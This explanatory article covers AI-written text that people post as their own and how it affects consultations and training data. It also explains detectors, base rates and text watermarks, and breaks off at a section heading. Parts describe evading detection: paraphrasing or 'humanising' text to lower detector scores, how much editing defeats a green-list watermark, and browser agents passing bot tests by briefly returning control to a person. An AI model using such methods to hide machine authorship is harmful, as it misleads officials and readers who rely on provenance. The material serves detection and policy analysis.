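# AI-written text posted by people: effects on public discourse and training data

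## What changes when a person posts text a model wrote

Relayed text is text that a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote entirely or mostly, and that a person posted or submitted as their own contribution. It appears in social media posts, survey answers, letters to public bodies and scientific papers. It differs from model-assisted text, which a person drafted and a model then edited, translated or extended, and from the output of bots, which are accounts run by software. People have relayed model text in large amounts since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The practice matters because officials, researchers and other readers treat writing as evidence of what its author thinks, and because AI developers train later models on writing collected from the public web.

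A resident in England who opposed an application for 160 new homes asked ChatGPT for help with an objection letter, then sent the council the entire conversation by mistake. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a Substack post critical of such objections, describes the exchange. ChatGPT first drafted a letter linking the resident's concerns to planning policy. The resident then asked "is there anything else you could add", and ChatGPT listed flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development. Nothing earlier in the conversation suggested that the resident had worried about any of these.

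Suppose the resident had sent only the finished letter, as intended. A planning officer would wrongly conclude that someone living near the site is worried about flooding. That mistake would be serious, because councils consult residents partly to learn things about an area that the officer and the applicant do not know. A moderator who checked that the sender was a real person would pass the letter as genuine. A pollster counting themes would add one to the tally for flood risk. If fifty neighbours put the same question to the same chatbot, the tally could rise by fifty without anyone having a new worry. If the council published the letter online, a model developer could collect it as a sample of how residents write.

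The resident may have read the list and come to agree with it. People often take arguments from newspapers and neighbours, and nobody discounts their letters for it. But an officer who has only the letter cannot tell whether the resident agrees with the arguments or just copied and pasted them.

### How models produce text and where they learn it

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "I object to the proposed", it might give "development" a probability of 60%, "application" 15% and "banana" almost nothing (the numbers are invented). Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

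P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Some detectors, which are programs that score how likely it is that a text came from a model, start from these same probabilities.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large training corpus of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) explains that training on this one task lets models write, summarize, translate and rewrite. A model with pretraining alone tends to continue a text when the user wanted an answer, so developers add a second stage based on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains another model to predict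 those choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the other model scores highly. This stage gives chatbots much of their helpful, orderly manner, which remains in the text when a user pastes an answer somewhere else.

Most of the text for pretraining comes from the public web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that goes back to 2008. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Common Crawl takes a snapshot of the observable web roughly once a month. It collects only publicly accessible pages, so sites behind paywalls and logins are probably underrepresented. For each page, it stores the full code and a text-only version. Neither version records how the text was written, and only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code. A developer can be fairly confident that a page in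 a 2021 snapshot is human writing, but has to guess about a page that first appears in 2026.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that earlier models therefore increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. Researchers also worry about model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models train on earlier models' output.

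### Why a bot check misses relayed text

Who runs the account and who wrote the text are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | A person wrote the text | A model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **A person runs the account** | An ordinary post | Relayed text |
| **Software runs the account** | A bot that repeats slogans or templates | A bot that uses a language model |

Researchers built bot detection to find software that repeats slogans and templates. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, describes the standard method of training a classifier on accounts already verified as bots or humans, using their profile data, content and network of contacts. Typical signs of a bot were very high posting rates, odd patterns of connections, heavy use of hashtags and simple replies.

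Such methods can work well on automated campaigns. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. Its health department used bot detection to identify 76% of them as fraudulent, according to *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), which cites a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study. Almost all of the bot responses were to multiple-choice questions, so the quality of their prose hardly mattered.

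Language models removed some of the old signs of a bot, since a bot can now post fluent and varied text. One response is to rely on signals that a model cannot rewrite. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one classifier on account age, follower counts, profile details and similar data, and another on features of the text. In a test on 730 Twitter accounts, the account-history classifier caught 277 of 314 bots and wrongly flagged 14 of 416 humans. The text classifier caught 213 and wrongly flagged 54. The accounts date from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT, so the test is weak evidence about today's bots.

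A better bot detector does not help with relayed text, though. The resident in the planning dispute is a real person with a normal history, so a classifier that labels them human is correct. A moderator would be wrong to infer from that label that the resident wrote the text.

The opposite mistake is to infer from the text what kind of account posted it. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) average the detector scores of a user's messages and treat users who post AI-generated content as "AI-powered social bots". Under that description, a person who runs every post through a chatbot would count as a bot. However, they warn that their models can mistake real people for bots, and they ask for human review before anyone punishes an account.

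Some accounts alternate between human and AI operation, so they don't fit in one cell of the table. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) calls these accounts "cyborgs."

### Why people relay

Many people have good reasons to let a model write for them. A scientist who has difficulty writing in English can use a model to produce a clear manuscript, and the research and ideas are still the scientist's own. An article in Local Government Lawyer makes a similar point about people who used to struggle with formal letters such as complaints and requests for information. Without a chatbot, they might not complain at all.

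The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, a service that scans a planning application and produces "policy-backed objections" for £45. Objector's co-founder argues that it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a planning consultant. The argument has force, since developers usually have their own consultants.

Speed is probably the most common reason people post text a model wrote, and the hardest to separate from the others. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) observes that fewer people used to object to planning applications, write to representatives or respond to consultations because doing so was slow or required expertise. Models remove much of that effort, which lets in people it had unfairly kept out as well as people who did not care enough to write before. One local resident in the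 English Midlands sent more than 500 objection emails about a single housing application, all apparently AI-generated. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that researchers at the Hertie School and the Centre for the Governance of AI found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed public use of AI for a surge in requests.

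Convenience and pay both encourage people to use model-written text. Email programs and social networks now put a writing or rewriting button next to the text box, so users can send or post a model's text without opening a chatbot. Some platforms pay users according to the engagement their posts attract, which rewards anyone who can post more. Online surveys pay per completed task. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's task marketplace used a language model for a paid summarizing job in 2023.

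### Degrees of help

"Written with AI" covers very different amounts of help. At the low end, a model corrects the spelling in a letter a person wrote. A model may also translate the letter, which replaces all the words but keeps the claims. With more help, the model turns a person's notes into prose, or the person types one line and pastes whatever comes back. At the high end, an agent (a model that can operate a browser by itself) reads the questions on a form, answers them and submits it.

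*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes this range among survey participants and finds no clear cut-offs along it. Agents also make human and automated accounts harder to distinguish, because the participant is a real person with a verified account, and the agent can briefly hand control back to them if a bot test appears.

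The range of AI involvement is hard to put on a scale. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes six levels: G0 is fully human writing, G1 is autocomplete and small suggestions, G2 is generation from a simple prompt, G3 from a detailed prompt, G4 through a conversation, and G5 through a structured process with several steps. The levels describe the process well but do not measure how much of the content is the person's own. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour (G4) may end up with a text much closer to their views than someone who types one line (G2).

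The planning conversation would be G4 throughout, although only the first draft, not the later additions, expressed the resident's concerns. For anyone who wants to know what residents think, who came up with the claims matters more than who worded them. The Substack post makes a similar distinction between using AI to tidy up your own thoughts and asking it what to think. East Sussex County Council's *Using AI to help draft information requests?* also warns that AI tools sometimes produce wording that goes beyond the information residents actually want.

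Officials also relay text from models, and the origin of that text can be complicated. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, in the US state of Georgia, gave ChatGPT data center regulations that another county had proposed and told it to "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". The city council later passed the ordinance unanimously. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a council member who did not know who had put the ordinance together but called it "really good work".

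### Where to draw the line

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) argues that "LLM-generated text" (LLM means large language model) has no agreed definition, so detection results mean less than they seem to. The paper compares three definitions from the research literature. The first covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a letter that a model only spell-checked. The second covers the output of a text-generation system built on a neural language model. The third covers only cohesive, grammatical and relevant model-generated content, so a rambling answer from a chatbot might not qualify.

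The difference between human and model text is how it was produced, but a detector can examine only the finished text, and the two kinds overlap. Developers also train many detectors on text that models produce from common, direct prompts, so the detectors may be less accurate on text from an unusual prompt or text that a person has edited.

Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, using four slightly different prompts. They tested the results with two configurations of Fast-DetectGPT, a freely available detector. In the first, Turing's original scored 33% for machine authorship, and the twenty model versions ranged from 19% to 79%, with ten scoring lower than the original. GPT-3.5's version scored 27% when the prompt was "Polish the following passage" and 79% when the same prompt began with "Please". Texts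 produced in nearly the same way can therefore get very different scores, though a test of one famous paragraph with one detector cannot show how detectors perform in general.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any percentage given without a definition, but researchers can still measure AI-written text if they define what counts. Visokay and colleagues count text "generated with or revised by" language models, which puts a polished page in the same category as a wholly generated one. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* argues instead for distinguishing degrees of involvement.

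An example with invented counts shows how much the choice matters. A council receives 1,000 letters, knows how each one was produced, and runs a detector on all of them.

| How the letter came about | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model involved | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| A person drafted it and a model corrected or translated it | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| A model wrote it wholly or largely | 180 | 20 | 200 |
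| All letters | 272 | 728 | 1,000 |

Three terms describe such a result. Prevalence is the true share of texts that count as model text under the study's definition. Sensitivity is the share of those texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of the remaining texts, the ones that count as human, that the detector wrongly flags. (Some studies report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

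If the council counts only relayed text, prevalence is 20% (200 of 1,000 letters), the detector's sensitivity is 90% (180 of 200), and its false positive rate is 11.5% (92 of 800). If the council counts any help from a model, prevalence doubles to 40%, sensitivity drops to 65% (260 of 400), and the false positive rate falls to 2% (12 of 600). The letters and the detector are the same in both cases. The detector flags 27.2% of the letters, which matches neither prevalence figure.

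Many detectors return a score, and the user decides how high it must be to flag a text. Pew used a detector that scores pages from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and flagged every page scoring 0.2 or above. A higher threshold would miss more model text and wrongly flag fewer human pages, but it would not change the true prevalence of model text.

Published figures can differ for all of these reasons at once. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites estimates that up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts show detectable AI modification, and a survey in which more than half of researchers reported seeking AI help with writing. Both figures can be right, because the first counts only abstracts with detectable traces, while the second counts people who have asked for any help.

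The choice of definition can determine whether a letter writer was wrongly accused. In the invented example, the detector flagged 80 people who had drafted their own letters and then had a model correct or translate them. All 80 flags were correct under the broad definition and wrong under the narrow one.

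## Judging whether a single text came from a model

An officer with one suspicious letter usually has only its wording to go on, unlike the council in the invented example of 1,000 letters, which knew how each letter came about. Detectors judge wording in two main ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, and others are classifiers trained on many texts of known origin. In 2026, asking a leading chatbot became a practical third option. A watermark, which is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices, can be stronger evidence where one exists.

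### Measuring predictability

Chatbots mostly pick high-probability tokens. People write to express a particular meaning, so they pick improbable words more often. A very predictable text is therefore more likely to have come from a model.

Predictability alone is a poor test of whether a model wrote a text, because it also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together. A test of raw predictability would therefore misclassify the text as human. A useful detector needs a baseline estimate of how predictable a text on the same subject would be if a model had written it.

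Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, take the baseline from the other words that could have stood in the same places. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Run the text through a language model to get the probability of every possible token at each position.
2. Use these probabilities to draw alternative tokens for each position, 10,000 sets by default, while keeping the original text as the context.
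3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities for the actual tokens, then do the same for each set of alternatives. A total closer to zero means a more probable text.
4. Compare the actual total with the alternatives:

score = (total for the text − average total for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

If a letter has a total of −210, and the alternatives average −240 with a standard deviation of 10, the letter scores 3. A letter with a total of −238 would score 0.2 against the same alternatives. Bao and colleagues found that model text typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0. In their tests, the method caught 80% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text.

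Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, gets its baseline from a second, closely related model. It first computes the text's log-perplexity, which is the average of −log(probability) over all tokens and measures how surprising the text is to the first model. It then computes the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising the two models' predictions are to each other at the same positions. The score is the ratio:

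Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Human text scores about 1 on average, and the detector flags anything below 0.901. If a text about an odd subject has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a baseline of 3.2, its score is 2.4/3.2, or 0.75, and the detector flags it. A text with the same log-perplexity but a baseline of 2.4 scores 1.0 and passes as human. The capybara text scored 0.73, so using the baseline allowed the detector to catch it. Across several kinds of document, Binoculars caught over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

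Both scores measure whether a similar model could easily have produced the text, which can be true of text a person wrote. The US Constitution gets a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in training data that models can reproduce it almost word for word. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three scored as machine-written. A letter full of standard legal phrases could also be misclassified, because such phrases are common in training data.

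### Learning from examples

Developers train a classifier on texts labeled as human or model-written, and it learns whatever patterns separate them, without needing a formula for what makes text predictable. The company Pangram Labs sells one of the best-known classifiers. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a training method called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. A synthetic mirror is a model-written counterpart to a particular human text, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on subject matter. Hard negatives are human texts that the classifier mistakes for model-written ones, and training on more of them reduces false accusations.

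If a classifier has only two labels, human and AI, neither fits a letter that a person drafted and ChatGPT polished. Such text is common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify the user's own text. The paper's detector, also called EditLens, estimates how much a model has edited a text. Pew used an open version of it to score web pages.

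To build EditLens, Thai and colleagues collected reviews, stories, news and educational pages that people wrote before ChatGPT. They had three models edit these texts using a list of 303 instructions, which ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting the whole piece. They then measured how much each text had changed in two ways. One measure compares the overall meaning of the two versions, and the other counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. Either measure gives a number from 0 to 1, and they trained a language model to predict that number from the edited version alone.

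A score of 0.5 therefore estimates how far a model moved the text from a human original that the detector never had. It does not mean that there is a 50% probability that a model wrote the text, or that a model wrote half the words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the scale of one open version of the detector into human (below 0.16), edited (0.16 to 0.63) and AI-generated (above 0.63). By that division, Pew's cut-off of 0.2 includes lightly edited pages as well as fully generated ones.

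In tests by Thai and colleagues, EditLens sorted texts into the same three groups with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero, another commercial detector, and 49% for Binoculars. EditLens did somewhat worse on emails and on text from a model it had not been trained on. Its score also fell by 0.33 on average when human experts edited model text. That is reasonable for a measure of AI editing, but it means a chatbot may still have written the first draft of a text with a low score.

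A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and separates the scope of the editing from its intensity. A letter that a model edited lightly throughout (scope 1.0, intensity 0.2) has the same total, 0.2, as one in which a model heavily rewrote a quarter of the text (scope 0.25, intensity 0.8). An officer might reasonably treat the two letters differently, especially if the rewritten quarter contains the only mention of flooding.

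### Asking a chatbot

Until recently, chatbots were bad at judging whether a text was AI-written. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models from three generations on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 model texts. The oldest models labelled nearly everything human. Those from 2024 and 2025 more often made the opposite mistake and flagged human writing. Average accuracy rose from 52% for the oldest generation to 94% for the 2026 models, although it varied widely among the 2026 models. Text from newer models was harder to detect.

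*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a simple prompt and no web access, caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, as did Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English documents by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, but the result isn't especially favorable to the company, since a general chatbot matched its product at about a fourteenth of the list price.

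Chatbots can also give reasons, which an officer can check, but the reasons are sometimes bad. Claude Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

Desai and colleagues also asked who came up with a text's ideas, as distinct from its wording. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised a model's ideas in 98% of texts that people had written in their own words, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Those texts were stories, however, and a plot gives a detector more evidence than an objection about drainage does, because a resident could easily think of flood risk without help.

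### Where detectors do worse

Pangram reports even lower error rates for its latest detector. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, and says the detector misses 0.34% of model text. Outside tests matter more, because a company's benchmark may not resemble the texts a user wants to check.

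Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It used 495 human passages from before 2022 and passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all about 500 words long. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%, and in scientific writing they missed about a quarter.

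Finding no errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The larger test, with 9,687 documents, lowers that limit to roughly 0.03%, though only for documents similar to those tested.

Paraphrasing hurts some detectors far more than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, compared detectors with human readers on news and magazine-style articles. The table gives the percentage of model-written articles that each caught. Each figure is based on 30 articles.

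| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, altered to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five experienced readers, majority vote | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 77 | 47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 60 | 73 | 7 |

Probability-based tests depend on the exact words, so rewording a text makes them less accurate. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) tested detectors on about 200 paraphrased texts in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*. On a measure that combines missed texts and false alarms, the score of Binoculars, a probability-based test, fell roughly twice as much as that of a trained classifier.

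Short texts give any detector less to measure. In Shportko and Verbitsky's test, the Binoculars signal kept growing until a text reached about 256 to 512 tokens, which is longer than most social media posts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used chat conversations made of short turns. Given one conversation between two people and one between a person and an AI, GPTZero picked the human pair 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it had to label one conversation with no second one to compare, as a moderator must with a single comment, its accuracy fell to 77%.

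Languages other than English are a bigger problem, at least for Binoculars. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 15% of the non-English model text in a multilingual benchmark, so they ran it only on English web pages. Hans and colleagues had already found that it missed much of the model text in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian, probably because the models it relies on write those languages poorly. It still rarely flagged human text in their test. A flag on an Urdu letter may therefore be some evidence that a model wrote it, but the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a person did.

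Whether lightly edited text counts as AI prose is partly a matter of definition. Desai and colleagues count any human text that passed through a model, and the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers left it out of the comparison on lightly edited texts. The best chatbot identified 81% of these texts as AI prose, a much lower share than for fully generated text.

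Detectors also disagree with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors agreed on 88%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Pew Research Center found 96% agreement between the open and commercial Pangram models on web pages, but most of the pages were human, so two detectors that each flagged a few pages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 for Pew's pages and 0.76 for the newspaper articles.

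### People as detectors

Russell and colleagues hired nine people to read articles and say which were AI-generated. Each model-written article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so readers couldn't use the subject to tell them apart. Four of the readers never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four caught 57% of the model articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

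The other five often used language models for writing or editing. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human-written ones, with no training or feedback from the researchers. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

The inexperienced readers took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically correct sentences. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

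A single experienced reader is much less reliable than five. One of the five caught 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new model, and none of those altered to seem human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch. The researchers looked for people with backgrounds similar to their first successful reader's, so the five do not represent all frequent users of ChatGPT.

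The skill may not carry over to conversation either. In the chat experiment that supplied Hager and colleagues with their transcripts, people correctly identified the human only about 55% of the time, and frequent chatbot users did no better. Short, casual turns contain few of the phrases and structures that helped readers recognize the AI-written articles. An editor who reads AI drafts all day could be excellent at judging press releases but still poor at judging social media replies.

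### What one flag is worth

The chance that a flagged text is AI-written depends partly on how common AI-written texts are among those tested. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The 1% is the share of human texts that get flagged, not the share of flagged texts that are human, so it doesn't follow that a flagged text has a 99% chance of being AI-written. The table shows what happens with 10,000 texts.

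| Prevalence | Model texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 70 of 7,000 | 97% |

In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

A flag from this detector is slightly more likely to be wrong than right when 1% of texts are AI-written, but it is strong evidence when 30% are.

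The false positive rate matters most when model text is rare. With 1% prevalence and a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 99% of flags are right. With a false positive rate of 4%, which was Originality.ai's rate on Epoch AI's human passages, 19% are right. The best current detectors have therefore made flags much more reliable, at least for English texts like those in the tests. An officer rarely knows the exact prevalence or how the detector performs on local letters, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

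Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false flag. If a student writes 20 essays without AI and a teacher runs each one through a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the student has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰, if the errors are independent). If something about the student's style triggers the detector, the errors are not independent, and several essays may be flagged.

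### Writers with English as a second language

That last possibility became the best-known objection to detectors in 2023. Liang and colleagues, as summarized by Hans and colleagues, found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of non-native speakers' essays for the TOEFL, an English exam. This is likely because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text more predictable.

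Those percentages no longer describe good detectors. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners, and it correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, whether or not the grammar had been corrected. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram was not biased against non-native writers. But the model card (a developer's description of a model) for the version that Pangram (2026) released in May lists fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement, so the earlier version still produced some.

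Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study by Li and Wan in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English. Pangram also acknowledged a slight rise in false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English documents when calculating their very low false positive rates, because some might contain machine translation. The best published error rates therefore offer little reassurance to a resident who writes a letter in Polish and translates it. An organisation that receives many such letters should test its detector on similar ones from before 2022.

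### Using a score

Detector scores work well for deciding what to read first. A council with 1,000 letters and time to examine only 50 closely can start with the highest-scoring ones. People will have written some of those 50, but reading them takes an officer only a few minutes and doesn't harm the senders. Researchers who want to estimate how many letters in the whole collection came from a model can also correct the total for the detector's known error rates. They can't make that correction for a single letter.

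Punishment is different because a mistake harms the person accused. Thai and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in detection, warn that false accusations can cause emotional trauma, damaged reputations and undeserved academic penalties. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for asking. According to Desai and colleagues, the writer was cleared of misconduct. Their results suggest that a chatbot's opinion has since become much better evidence, but it's still an opinion about the text, and a fair inquiry also needs evidence about how the person wrote it.

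A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. For this reason, Visokay and colleagues decided against using Pangram 4 as an independent check on the open Pangram model. Drafts, notes or a conversation with the writer are more useful. If a letter about 160 new homes mentions flooding and gets a high score, the officer can call the resident and ask where the water collects.

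## Proving origin with watermarks, records and disclosure

An officer can phone a resident to check the origin of one letter, but checking a thousand letters requires evidence that accompanies the text or that someone else has on file. A model's provider can build a pattern into the words or keep a copy of them, the writer's software can record the typing, and the writer can disclose that a model helped. When people copy the text into a form, they lose much of this evidence, often unintentionally.

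### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that is simple enough to work through by hand. For every token, the provider's software does the following:

1. It computes the model's usual score for each token in the vocabulary.
2. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
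3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens (often half), and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

Suppose a model writing an objection letter has reached "the new homes would bring more", and the next word is equally likely to be "traffic" or "noise", both of which read naturally. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If "noise" is green and "traffic" is red, the probability of "noise" rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the previous word, so "traffic" may be favoured elsewhere.

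After "National Planning Policy", the model might give "Framework" a 99.9% probability. Even if "Framework" is red and every alternative is green, that probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore appears mostly where several next words were plausible, and text full of fixed names and stock phrases contains little of it.

To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In text without the watermark, chance alone decides whether a word is green. *Watermarking Notes* gives the consequence: the count follows a binomial distribution, with mean γT for a text of T tokens. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count, g, lies above that mean:

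z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1−γ))

An unwatermarked letter of 200 words should have about 100 green words if each word counts as one token and γ is 0.5. The standard deviation is √50, or 7.07. If 130 words are green, z = 30/7.07 = 4.2. An unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives about 3 false positives per 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

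If the resident keeps the first 100 words and replaces the rest with their own, the kept half should contain about 65 green words and the new half about 50, or 115 in total. The expected z is 15/7.07, or 2.1, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would usually miss the letter. About one unmarked text in 60 scores 2.1 or higher.

Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because each green list depends on the previous word. If the resident replaces half the words at random, only a quarter of the positions keep both their original word and the one before it, and the expected z drops to about 1.1. Longer text raises z, so in an 800-word letter with the second half replaced, the expected z is back at 4.2.

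Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that removing a watermark is difficult, but their example starts with a much stronger one. Someone changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text that was entirely green. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, the changed token and the one after it, so at least 600 green tokens remain and the z-score is still at least 6.3. How much editing a watermark survives therefore depends on how strongly the provider applied it and how long the text is.

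### SynthID-Text and its live trial

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can slightly lower the quality of the text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in 2022, proposed a scheme that leaves them unchanged. A model already picks its tokens at random, so the provider can replace the random numbers with numbers that depend on a key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knows the digits can check the moves afterwards.

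SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea through a tournament. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the steps. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom number, called a g-value. It then compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value in each pair advances to the next round, or layer, until one is left.

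In an invented example, the four candidates are "traffic", "noise", "pollution" and "noise" again. In the first round, "traffic" and "pollution" have a value of 1 and "noise" has 0, so "traffic" and "pollution" each beat a "noise". In the second round, the values are new, with 0 for "traffic" and 1 for "pollution", so "pollution" goes into the letter. A detector with the key can recompute the two values for "pollution", both 1, whereas the values for a word that a person picked would average 0.5. The detector averages the values over the whole text. If all four candidates had been "Framework", the tournament would not have affected the choice of word.

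Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. In a live trial, it gave some users watermarked answers, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. The trial is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, although Google ran it and published only the totals. The trial also used a configuration that, by design, doesn't change the quality of any single answer. The ratings can't show whether a detector would still find the watermark after someone had pasted and edited an answer.

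Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection using the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On computer code it did little better than chance. These results are poor compared with those of the best style-based detectors. But the researchers used a simple detector and default settings, so the companies' own systems may do better.

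A watermark has one clear advantage over judging style. The detector looks for a key, so a person who writes simple, predictable English is no more likely to trigger it than anyone else.

### Who marks text in 2026

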